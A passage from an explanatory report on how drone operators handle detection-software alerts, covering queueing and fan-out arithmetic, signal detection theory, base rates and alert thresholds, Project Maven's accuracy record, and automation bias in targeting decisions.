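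Checking alerts also takes time. At 90 seconds each, 30 alerts an hour take 45 minutes, and 40 take the whole hour. In the first example, each drone needs 20 seconds of attention in every 80, or 15 minutes an hour, so four drones fill the hour. If the operator also has to check 30 alerts, they have time for only one drone, unless checking an alert can replace a routine look at the same feed.

These calculations assume the operator checks each drone intermittently, which suits a drone flying a search pattern but not the minutes before a strike. If somebody could walk into the target area at any moment, the acceptable neglect time is close to zero and the formula gives one drone per operator.

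### What the averages leave out

The alert calculation assumes that alerts arrive neatly one after another. Suppose instead that they arrive at random, that each takes exactly 90 seconds, and that the operator does nothing else. Queueing theory then gives the average wait before the operator opens an alert:

average wait = ρ × s ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ))

Here s is the time per alert and ρ is the share of the hour that alerts occupy. At 20 alerts an hour, ρ is 0.5 and the average wait is 45 seconds. At 30 an hour, the average wait is 135 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to drive almost 1.9 km. At 36 an hour, it is nearly seven minutes, even though the operator has six free minutes in the hour.

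Because alerts arrive at random, they also sometimes overlap. At 30 alerts an hour, there is a 53% chance that at least one more will arrive while the operator is checking the current one. The operator must then finish the check, cut it short, or leave it and come back.

An operator who comes back to a feed has to work out again which way the camera is facing and who was where. If this takes 10 seconds per visit, the 20-second interaction becomes 30 seconds and the fan-out drops from 4 to 3. Many displays make this harder by splitting the picture into separate camera feeds, data panels and maps, as *FleetScape* points out. Operators must then line up these views in their heads.

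Fan-out also doesn't account for what the operator was doing a moment ago. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested whether this matters with 34 people recruited online in Britain and the United States. The participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the participants named its colour and rated their mental workload.

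When the number of drones rose or fell by only two between clips, accuracy hardly changed. But after a small reduction, people tended to report a workload at least as high as when the number had stayed the same. Accuracy fell after increases of eight or more and improved slightly after reductions of that size. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones gradually and consider it impractical to set one manageable number for all swarms.

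Spotting a missing dot is very different from interpreting video, and software could often report a lost drone automatically. The effect of a sudden jump may still carry over, since an operator who takes over a colleague's feeds during a firefight faces a similar jump. Workload can affect judgement as well as detection. Operators under strain may fall back on rules of thumb when they revise their view of a situation, according to *Multimodal feedback enhances human belief updating performance and reduces cognitive load*.

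### Summaries and rapid presentation

Danish emergency workers have said they could not watch more than four live feeds carefully enough to search for a missing person. Software could instead pick out possible people, clothes and vehicles and present them as still images that rescuers can look through at their own pace.

In a Danish trial in 2023, eight licensed drone pilots used two versions of such a summary. Five were students, two were emergency drone operators and one was a developer. Each summary held 62 images, and the pilots had five minutes to find the six that showed a missing person or his belongings. They could filter the images by time and by type of object.

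With the filter controls on the same page as the images, the pilots found 3.4 of the six on average and wrongly marked five others. With the controls on a separate page, they found 4.8 and wrongly marked one. But each version had a different missing person, so one search may have been easier. The pilots who used the filters most did not find more. Six of the eight agreed that they had become so absorbed in one item that they lost track of the rest.

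The trial shows that people can get through a summary quickly, but nobody in it watched the video, so it does not show that a summary works better. The experimenters also chose and labelled the images by hand, so the pilots never had to cope with a detector that had missed the person. The pilots also had a description to match, which a screener watching a compound often lacks. A rescuer who knows to look for a striped shirt and a black bicycle can discard most images at a glance.

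Rapid presentation speeds this up much further. Software cuts imagery into snippets and shows a viewer several per second, and the viewer presses a button when something relevant appears. Marathe and colleagues also recorded viewers' brain activity through scalp electrodes and trained software to recognise the response to a target.

Showing images quickly makes viewers' responses ambiguous. At two images a second, a press 0.7 seconds after one image is also 0.2 seconds after the next, so software has to work out which image the viewer meant. In the researchers' simulations, estimates of how many targets viewers had caught became less accurate as the images came faster.

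The experiment with brain signals included targets, plain backgrounds and non-targets that resembled the targets. When the researchers kept only the results in which the software was most confident, errors on targets and backgrounds fell almost to zero, but errors on the lookalikes stayed high regardless of confidence. Having a person label the low-confidence images reduced all three kinds of error, but that person would never see a lookalike that the software had confidently misclassified. A man with a shovel can look like a man with a rifle, so rapid presentation is better suited to choosing footage for closer review than to identifying what it shows.

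### Maps that hide single items

Drone operators also use a shared map that shows friendly forces, suspected targets and other intelligence. Much of this information is irrelevant to their own task, and some operators rely on the camera alone. Most of these maps let users hide whole layers. But an operator who hides a layer to remove old vehicle sightings could also hide, for example, a vehicle that is now approaching the target.

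Zak and colleagues tried to build a filter that evaluates each item separately. Thirteen professional military drone operators flew a simulated 12-minute mission supporting a battalion attacking an urban neighbourhood. The researchers paused the mission from time to time and asked the operators to label items as very important, important, neutral or disturbing, and to draw their current area of interest. The operators supplied 1,203 labels in 88 sessions. The researchers then used machine-learning models to try to predict the labels from 35 measures, such as an item's distance from where the camera was pointing.

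The researchers' chosen model confused important items with disturbing ones 25.9% of the time. In many cases it also rated the four labels almost equally, so a slight change in its inputs could have hidden an item or brought it back. The researchers consider this error rate reasonable for a model of human preferences with limited data. It would be hard to defend in a filter that hides items before a strike, though perhaps less so in one that only dims them.

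It is also unsettled how the filter should use the predictions. Zak and colleagues propose either showing more items near the operator's area of interest, because the operator needs information there, or showing fewer, because clutter distracts most there. Both arguments are plausible. In a later experiment with two update rates for the filter, operators had better situation awareness and lower workload when the map refreshed more often. This is encouraging, but an operator can feel well informed by an uncluttered map even when the filter has left out something important, such as a school.

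### Advice for an operator of several drones

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, filtered the operator's choices as well as the images. Participants supervised six simulated drones searching a town for missing people. When detection software on a drone found what might be a person, it sent an alert that the operator had to confirm or reject. The operator also dealt with malfunctions and could change the drones' height, speed and alert thresholds.

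The advising agent ranked the possible actions and suggested up to three, which the operator could ignore. To build it, the researchers recorded people doing the task without help and generated about 1,000 altered versions of their sessions. They then trained a model to predict which action would lead to the best result over the rest of the mission.

With the agent, participants found 20% more people and the drones scanned 26.2% more of the area. Workload scores were almost the same, at 57.5 with the agent and 58.9 without. Part of the explanation may be that participants changed the search settings more often, 6.75 times per mission instead of 2.25, mostly on the agent's advice.

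Operators can miss an agent's advice while they are handling alerts. In an early version, the agent's messages had a separate tab, and operators who felt pressed to answer the drones often missed them. The researchers then put both kinds of message in one list, in different colours. The suggestions still lagged by a few seconds, and participants handled many alerts without waiting for them.

The researchers also used recordings from eight operators to simulate the effect of different alert thresholds. Raising the thresholds led to the most people found for five operators, and leaving them unchanged was best for the other three, so lowering them was never best. An operator can evidently find fewer people with a more sensitive detector if its alerts take up too much time.

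Most participants were technology workers or computer science students with some experience of video games. They earned 15 cents for each person they found, and success meant finding more people. The result probably carries over to military search, where the operator must also divide time between drones and alerts. It is much weaker evidence about targeting, because a hurried "yes" can kill someone in a strike, whereas in a rescue it sends a team to the wrong place.

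### When filtering saves work and when it moves it

Porat and colleagues also had five operators monitor the health of several drones, without any video. At first the operators compared each drone's readings with a paper checklist, which took five minutes per drone. With five drones, they could not imagine adding a sixth. When the display marked abnormal values and showed all the drones at once, a check took two minutes and operators noticed most faults within about five seconds. With a single status icon per drone, they could supervise 15 to 17 drones.

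The software could do this safely because the manufacturer had already defined a normal reading, so nobody needed to study the engine data when an icon was green. No comparable standard defines what is normal for a group of men beside a truck, and a person the software hasn't marked on a feed may still matter.

The researchers then added graphs of how each reading had changed. Operators had needed 13 minutes on average to find the cause of a fault, but with the graphs they took less than five minutes in 95% of cases. However, they could supervise only about ten drones, because they spent more of their time investigating. The graphs therefore helped operators understand faults but made it harder to reduce staff.

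Filtering can leave people with nearly as much to do, as it does in network security. Software condenses traffic into alerts, but analysts must investigate each one, and most are false. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes this as tedious, monotonous work that demands long periods of close attention. Watching the original feed could be described the same way. A drone detector that flags every warm rock likewise saves little work. Layer-based maps add a different task, because operators have to switch layers on and off at the busiest moments of a mission.

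Some of the largest increases in drones per operator came from letting software act without the operator's explicit approval. In earlier experiments that Porat and colleagues review, one person could control 4 or 5 vehicles when the software needed approval for each suggestion, and 8 to 12 only when it went ahead unless the operator objected in time. That may be acceptable for route planning, but with weapons the operator would supervise attacks instead of approving each one.

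Filtering saves the most effort when people know what they are looking for, can check a result quickly and lose little by skipping the rest. Searching open sea for boats meets these conditions fairly well, but deciding whether to attack one meets fewer of them because the decision also depends on who else is on board or nearby. A detector can shorten the search by marking the boat, but someone still has to watch the water around it for as long as an attack remains possible.

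## What does an alert tell the operator, and where should its threshold be set?

Detection software usually scores each object on a feed by how closely it resembles the kind of object it was built to detect. If the score passes a threshold, the display shows an alert. Some harmless objects score highly and some real targets score poorly, so the software will make mistakes at any threshold.

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the early 1950s, sorts the software's results into four kinds. An alert is a hit if the object is of the type sought and a false alarm if it is not. If the software raises no alert, a sought object is a miss and any other object is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of sought objects that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other objects that do.

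Suppose that software examines 10,000 objects, of which 20 are rocket launchers. At a lenient setting, it has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. At a strict setting, the rates are 60% and 0.5%.

| Result | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 18 | 12 |
| Misses | 2 | 8 |
| False alarms | 499 | about 50 |
| Correct rejections | 9,481 | about 9,930 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 3.5% | 19% |

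The strict setting makes each alert more believable, but the software overlooks four times as many launchers.

A measure called d′ ("d-prime") separates the quality of a detector from the choice of threshold. In the simplest model, the scores of launchers and of other objects form two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

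Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The lenient setting gives a d′ of 2.9 and the strict one 2.8, so they could almost be the same detector set at two different thresholds. Raising d′ requires better images or better software. With a d′ of 4 and the same 90% hit rate, the 499 false alarms would fall to about 33.

### Rare targets and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is right:

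P(launcher, given an alert) = b × h ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

The base rate b is the share of all objects that are launchers, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. If b is 0.002, and the lenient setting has an h of 0.9 and an f of 0.05, about 3.5% of alerts are for real launchers.

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before any alert, the odds that an object is a launcher are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. An alert is 18 times as likely for a launcher as for anything else (90% ÷ 5%), so it raises the odds to 18 to 499, which means the object is still probably something else.

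A supplier might call this software "90% accurate" because it finds 90% of launchers. Accuracy also commonly means the share of all objects that the software sorts correctly. By that measure, the lenient setting is 95% accurate and the strict one 99.4%, but a program that never raised an alert would be 99.8% accurate, because nearly all the objects are not launchers. For 90% of lenient alerts to be right, the software could raise only two false alarms among the 9,980 other objects, a rate of 0.02%.

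Even an excellent detector has this problem. Marathe and colleagues simulated people viewing images in rapid succession, and used a 99% hit rate with 1% false alarms as an example of excellent performance. At those rates, the 10,000 objects would produce about 20 hits and 100 false alarms, so only about one alert in six would be right.

Alerts would be much more reliable if launchers were common. With 5,000 launchers among the 10,000 objects, the lenient setting would give 4,500 hits and 250 false alarms, so 95% of alerts would be right. A trial on a range full of target vehicles can therefore make alerts look much more reliable than they will be over a town.

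The meaning of a false-alarm rate also depends on what the testers count. Software that examines 30 video frames a second examines 108,000 in an hour. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would then give the operator about 108 false alarms an hour, if the rate is per frame and every flagged frame produces a separate alert.

### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If correct results cost nothing, the software should raise an alert when the expected cost of staying silent is higher than the expected cost of alerting. That gives a simple rule, where p is the probability that the object is of the sought type:

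alert if p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Engineers can also write the rule in terms of the evidence from the object itself:

alert if L > ((1 − b) ÷ b) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

L is how many times more likely the object's score is if the object is a launcher than if it is something else. The threshold for L should be higher when launchers are rarer and lower when missing one would be more serious.

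In the example, the lenient setting finds six more launchers but also raises 449 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if missing a launcher is more than about 75 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

The lenient setting also takes more of the operator's time. At 90 seconds per check, the 517 lenient alerts take almost 13 hours and the 62 strict ones about an hour and a half. An operator who has only an hour and a half and receives the alerts in no useful order would find about two launchers at the lenient setting, compared with 12 at the strict setting. This may be why lowering the alert thresholds never helped the operators in Barr and colleagues' rescue simulations. Sorting the lenient alerts by score would remove the disadvantage, since the operator would check the 62 highest-scoring alerts first.

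The consequences of an error also vary with the place. In the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson says people involved in US military AI distinguished between using algorithms at sea, where a mistaken shot may hit only water, and in a city, where it hits civilians. A threshold that engineers chose for ships in open water would be a poor default for trucks in a market.

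### From "look here" to "attack this"

A false alarm does much more harm if the operator responds with a missile than with a second look. If a commander considers overlooking a launcher 100 times as bad as wasting a check, the software should send an alert whenever the probability of a launcher is above about 1%. The lenient alerts, which have an average probability of 3.5%, are then worth checking. If the commander considers attacking the wrong object 99 times as bad as letting a launcher go, an attack would require a probability above 99%. Starting from the same base rate, the evidence needed to justify an attack would have to be roughly 10,000 times as strong as the evidence needed to justify a check.

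These ratios are invented, and the law of armed conflict does not set any such number. Even an operator who was certain that an object was a launcher could not tell from the alert whether attacking it would be proportionate, because the alert does not include a count of the people around it.

Additional evidence can raise the probability that the object is a launcher enough to close the gap, if the evidence is independent. If two unrelated sources each had the lenient setting's error rates and both indicated a launcher, the probability would rise to 39%, and a third would raise it to 92%. But running the same software on the next frame adds very little, because a water tank that resembles a launcher in one frame will probably resemble it in the next. Radar is a more useful check because its weaknesses differ from a camera's. An analyst who examines the object before seeing the software's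 label is also a more useful check.

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth made a similar point as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government. He told The Cipher Brief that he wanted several overlapping sources behind a positive identification. He also said that telling combatants from non-combatants takes "layers" of evidence (Defense One, *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats*, 2025).

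### When the confidence figure is wrong

Many displays show a confidence score beside each alert. To check the scores' calibration, testers collect all the alerts with a confidence of, for example, about 90% and count how many were right. If the software is well calibrated, about nine in ten will have been right. Calibration alone doesn't make the scores useful, though. A program that gave every one of the 10,000 objects a 0.2% chance of being a launcher would be perfectly calibrated if 20 of them were launchers, but it wouldn't help the operator tell which ones they were.

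Even if the images look just like the training data, confidence can be misleading when launchers are rarer than they were in training. Suppose half the objects in the training collection are launchers, and the software is right 95% of the time when its confidence is 95%. Since launchers and other objects are equally common in that collection, the evidence behind a 95% score favors a launcher by 19 to 1. Among the 10,000 objects, where 1 in 500 is a launcher, the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 499, a probability of 3.7%. The display will still show 95% unless engineers correct for the new base rate.

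A change in the images can be worse, because the software may no longer recognise the object at all. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, December 2021) describes the most quoted example, a US Air Force test. An experimental program had worked well with a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Testers then gave it data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was about 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data. Military Times later reported the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", without mentioning the change of sensor.

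An ordinary confidence score doesn't measure how unfamiliar an image is. Many classifiers divide 100% of their confidence among a fixed set of classes, so if the only classes are "launcher", "truck" and "car", the classifier has to give a piece of farm machinery one of those labels, and may do so with high confidence.

A model's success rate also depends on the background. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book on the US military's Project Maven, models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Snow and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused problems in Ukraine.

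The usual remedy is more training data from the new conditions, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missile launchers are much harder to collect than pictures of traffic lights. Developers sometimes generate artificial images instead. The NGA has also been testing a system called GAMBLER that lets troops build models from what their own drones and hand-held sensors record. Recalibrating the confidence scores requires local examples with known answers, which are likely to be scarcest at the start of an operation, when the conditions are newest.

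### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, is the best-known attempt to put such detectors into military use. It was originally meant to find objects in drone video, and it later added satellite images and other data. Developers train the models on pictures of tanks, vehicles or buildings that people have labelled, and one model may need 10,000 such pictures. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the objects his agency searches for in satellite pictures occupy about 0.02% of the field of view. On a high-definition screen, that would be a patch about 20 pixels square.

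The first detectors went to US special operations forces in Somalia and worked badly. Manson told Hendrix that they assessed each video frame separately, so the marks flickered on and off. One would expect this when an object's score fluctuates around the threshold. The software also flagged far too much, and analysts soon stopped using it. A specialist then helped them adjust it, including the choice of marking people with a box or a solid blob. A blob could hide a weapon on someone's shoulder. During a live raid, one of the algorithms detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed.

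The Maven Smart System is a separate product of the same project. The think tank CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that it is a software platform, built mainly by the company Palantir, that displays Maven's detections on a map alongside many other kinds of data. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Language models in the system can search thousands of detections for patterns over time. If a farm's irrigation trailers set off the launcher alert every morning, these false alarms will look like a consistent pattern of launcher activity.

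In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, compares the available aircraft or weapons, orders the strike and watches the result on a single platform. Staff previously moved the information by hand between eight or nine systems. CSIS argues that the single platform speeds up decisions without a loss of rigour, and the platform does let people validate the software's labels. But an officer quoted in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept." If operators check no more carefully than that, a threshold that engineers chose for drawing attention to possible targets in effect determines what is attacked.

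The system spread quickly in 2026, when US forces also used it in the war with Iran. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record by the end of September, which would give it a regular place in the defence budget. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that the order also moved responsibility for the system from the NGA to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that it would be "a big deal" if the military began targeting directly from the system instead of having people review its suggestions.

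CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves, in October 2026. Until then, only certain units had access, and only through one secret network.

### How accurate are the detectors?

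The public figures on Maven are few and mostly old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that its first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into combat trials. Kraus, reviewing Manson's book, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. The two figures may describe different deployments, but they could also both be true of the same software, just as the lenient setting in the launcher example finds 90% of the launchers even though more than 96% of its alerts are wrong.

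The most familiar comparison between Maven and human analysts comes from Bloomberg's podcast *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (February 2024). It reports that people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time, and Maven about 60%. Experts told Bloomberg that Maven's figure could fall as low as 30% when there was snow or cloud in the image, or when the software was searching for a new type of object.

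In 2026 Military Times reported these numbers for "objects" instead of tanks, put the lowest below 30% and attributed that figure to Pentagon data. The podcast does not describe the test images or give a false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell from the figures how likely a Maven alert was to be right.

The software could still help an analyst who finds more tanks than it does. If a person finds 84% of tanks, the software finds 60%, and their misses are unrelated, together they will find about 94%. The real gain would be smaller because a tank under snow is hard for both to find, but the man in the bushes shows that software can catch something people overlook.

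The figures date from early 2024 and may no longer hold, because developers revise Maven often. Bloomberg reports that the Smart System went through more than 50 rounds of improvement in its first ten months of supporting Ukraine, starting in 2022. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven has improved its models "to meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking, but gives no numbers. The Modern War Institute (2026), at the US military academy at West Point, is more cautious, saying that algorithms can process more data than people but are not necessarily more accurate.

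Whitworth mainly measured progress by speed, telling The Cipher Brief that the delay before a detection appeared had fallen by 80% in a year. Faster detections are useful against moving targets because the location is more recent, but speed alone doesn't make a detection more likely to be correct.

The NGA has also begun to accredit detection models. Whitworth told DefenseScoop (2024) that good models matter because whether an attack is correct or ends in a national apology depends on positive identification. MeriTalk reported that by the time Maven had about 20,000 users, the agency had accredited two models, one of them Maven's, and introduced a standard "model card" to describe them. A card could be useful to a commander if it gave the model's hit and false-alarm rates for the terrain below the drone.

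The US Army has been developing aided target recognition software for small drones. ExecutiveGov reports that in 2026 an Army research centre tested the software with an operational unit and used soldiers' feedback to adapt it to drone missions. The Army trains the models on images from many environments so they can find camouflaged targets in poor conditions. It also planned a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona and was pairing the software with a system for coordinating groups of drones. ExecutiveGov gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear whether the wider training has solved Maven's problem with snow and new targets.

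Camouflage was still a serious obstacle to automatic targeting in Ukraine in 2026. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting caught less than half of the targets because they were all camouflaged. He thought it worked better in large offensives, where targets are in the open. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

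### What the software is not looking for

Defense One reports that Maven is mainly used to find potential targets, so developers must train it to find specific things. Similarly, in the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, a researcher describes software that automatically detects "threat information" and relays it to a squad. A detector like this can flag a truck or a rifle, but it won't flag a line of washing, a school bag or a group of women at a well unless somebody has trained it to.

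This biases the search toward finding weapons. Suppose software checks a man with a shovel for weapons 20 times, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one weapon alert would be 64%. Successive frames are not independent, so the real chance would be lower, but each check still gives the software another opportunity to misclassify the shovel as a rifle. If it has no class for shovels, it can never alert the operator that the man is holding one, however many times it checks.

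In the demonstration of Maven that Manson describes to Bloomberg, yellow boxes mark points of interest and blue boxes mark things not to hit, such as schools, hospitals and friendly forces. The blue boxes help if the information behind them is correct and current. But a family walking past a launcher can't be marked on a map years in advance, as a school can, and has to be noticed at the time.

Supporters of Maven argue that better detectors would save civilians. Kraus quotes a team member who claimed that AI on drone feeds would have prevented the deaths of ten civilians in a 2021 US strike in Kabul, in which Maven played no part. Software can already count people in an image, so it could plausibly be used to look for civilians. But that use would need its own training data and tests, because a high hit rate for trucks doesn't show that the software can find a child beside one.

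The threshold for flagging a possible child should be low, because a false alarm means another look or a delayed strike, while a miss could mean a death. But it shouldn't be so low that every shadow triggers an alert, because operators come to disregard frequent false alarms.

The meaning of an absent alert also depends on what the software can detect. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a child is close enough to a truck for a missile to hurt them. If the software looks only for vehicles, the absence of an alert about children leaves the chance at 30%. If it can find children with a 60% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, the absence of an alert lowers the chance to 15%. With a 90% hit rate and the same false-alarm rate, the chance falls to 4%. In all three cases, the operator sees the same picture of a truck with one box around it.

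## How do people misjudge a filtered feed?

An operator can know an alert's hit rate and false-alarm rate and still respond badly to it. Some people accept a wrong label without looking closely, while others ignore a correct one because earlier alerts wasted their time. Operators may also stop checking parts of the picture the software hasn't marked.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without adequate checking. It can lead to errors of commission, such as firing at a man with a shovel because software labelled the shovel a rifle, and errors of omission, such as failing to look for a child because the software marked only the truck.

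The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is how readily someone acts on an alert, from reliance, which is how far they relax when there is none. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and misses mainly reduce reliance.

### Accepting a wrong answer

People often defer to a machine when they cannot check it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

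The robot warned participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its answers were random. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. Accuracy in these trials fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. Participants kept their first answer more often when it was right, so they were not following the robot entirely blindly. When the robot agreed with them, their confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100, even though its random agreement was not evidence that they were right.

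The robot's manner made little difference. Online, participants deferred 68% of the time to a humanlike robot that talked and gestured, and 65% of the time to one that showed its verdict in a text box. A plain label on a drone operator's screen could therefore be quite persuasive.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not model military target identification. The task mostly tested memory for a symbol, whereas a screener can often replay the video or ask for a closer view.

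People seem to accept fewer wrong answers when they can check them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a test of 236 West Point cadets, who had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

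In the easier rounds, the picture showed enough to determine the answer. When the AI's advice was wrong in these rounds, the cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. These rates look low compared with those in the robot experiment partly because they include trials in which the participant had already given the same wrong answer and so could not switch to it.

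Differences in skill, rather than attitudes to AI, may also explain part of the gap between the cadets and the public. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, about the rate expected from guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to reject advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

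The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. Calling the adviser an AI or a person made no significant difference. A commander might therefore accept a screener's mistaken radio report of a rifle as readily as a mistaken label on a screen.

### Seeing what one expects

Participants in both experiments gave their own answer before receiving any advice. On a drone's feed, the label often appears with the picture, so the operator may never form an opinion independently of the label.

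Expectations matter most when the picture is unclear. If the man with the long object is only a few pixels wide, a screener who has just heard radio traffic about an ambush may see a rifle, as the crew over Uruzgan may have done, while one who has watched farmers all morning may see a shovel.

Using background knowledge like this is often sensible. Most long objects beside an irrigation ditch are tools, and a screener who ignored that would report many rifles that were not there. But the screener can mislead the commander by reporting the result as an independent observation. If an intercepted phone call led the screener to see a rifle, the commander may count the call and the rifle as two pieces of evidence, although the image added almost nothing.

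The robot experiment is only indirect evidence for this effect because it did not vary what people expected before they saw an image. It does show that unsure people are easier to sway. In the laboratory, participants who reversed their answers had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Blurred video probably leaves screeners unsure more often than sharp video does, so they may rely on the label most when the software also has the least information to work with.

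### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) measured compliance and reliance by tracking where 39 student pilots looked. Each pilot flew a simulated drone to a series of places and inspected them through its camera. Along the way, the pilots searched for small camouflaged targets and watched gauges for faults in the aircraft.

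One group had no alerts. Another heard an alert for every fault and no false alarms. The alerts for the other two groups were 60% reliable. One of these groups had three false alarms and one miss, and the other had one false alarm and three misses.

| Alerts | Faults caught when busy | Average response time when busy | Time to look at the gauges after an alert when busy | Camouflaged targets found when less busy | Viewing time spent on the gauges when less busy |
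|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11 s | – | 89% | 13% |
| Perfect | 100% | 5 s | 4.5 s | 82% | 6% |
| Mainly false alarms | 42% | 23 s | 16 s | 75% | 11% |
| Mainly misses | 58% | 15 s | 4 s | 61% | 19% |

False alarms made pilots less responsive to alerts. Pilots who had experienced them took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, then several more to check whether it was real. When busy, they caught fewer than half of the faults, far fewer than pilots with no alerts. This happened even though at least two-thirds of their alerts were right. An operator in the launcher example would have much better reason to ignore alerts, because only 3.5% of those at the lenient setting were right.

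Missed alerts made pilots rely less on the alert system. Pilots whose alerts sometimes failed to sound still looked at the gauges within about four seconds when an alert did sound. But they no longer trusted silence to mean that the gauges were normal, so they watched the gauges more than pilots without alerts did and spent less time on the camera picture. They also found the fewest camouflaged targets, although this difference was only marginally significant.

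Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, found the same pattern in two drone simulations with 32 and 24 participants. Participants did worse on the task the alerts covered when the system gave false alarms, and worse on the other tasks when it missed events. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent. But the eye-tracking results suggest some overlap, because pilots with frequent false alarms watched the gauges almost twice as much as pilots with perfect alerts.

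These alerts were sounds that signaled faults in the aircraft, not boxes around people, and each group had only about ten pilots. The experimenters also told the pilots whether to expect mainly false alarms or mainly misses. Drone operators seldom have such clear information about a detector, and experience teaches them more about its false alarms than its misses. They can see that an alert was false when they check it, but if they and the software both miss a child, they won't find out unless someone reviews the footage later. Operators can therefore come to distrust alerts while still assuming that no alert means nobody is there.

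Pilots with perfect alerts spent less than half as much time checking the gauges as those without alerts. This was sensible, because the absence of an alert always meant that the gauges were normal. Checking so little would be dangerous with a detector that seemed perfect only because nobody had noticed its misses.

### Overlooking what the software has not marked

A box around one object can draw attention away from everything else. In *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) studied displays that add computer-generated marks, or cues, to a view of the surroundings. Cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Psychologists call this narrowing of focus attentional tunnelling.

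People noticed more of the unexpected targets when the cues were only partly reliable, presumably because they kept searching on their own. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which similarly found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

The cue that helps people most can also mislead them most. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) tested cues in an augmented-reality headset in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*. In the rare cases when the most effective cue was wrong, people were more likely to follow it without carefully examining the image.

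A detector with an excellent record of finding trucks could therefore make an operator less likely to see a child beside one. This is not a reason to make software less reliable on purpose, since the student pilots did badly with faulty alerts.

People can also miss a change in something they are already watching, an effect called change blindness. In a standard laboratory test, psychologists alternate two versions of a photograph with a brief blank between them. People can take many seconds to find a large difference that they would spot almost at once without the blank. A sudden change normally catches the eye because it looks like movement, but the blank hides that movement.

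A person's view of a drone feed is often interrupted. The picture may freeze when the radio link weakens, the sensor operator may switch from infrared to daylight, or a screener may glance at the chat window. If two people get out of a truck during the gap, the picture afterward still shows a truck and some people. A tracking box that stays on the truck throughout can add to the impression that nothing has happened.

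### When two checks are really one

A common safeguard is to have a person check what the software finds. How much this adds depends on what the person can see:

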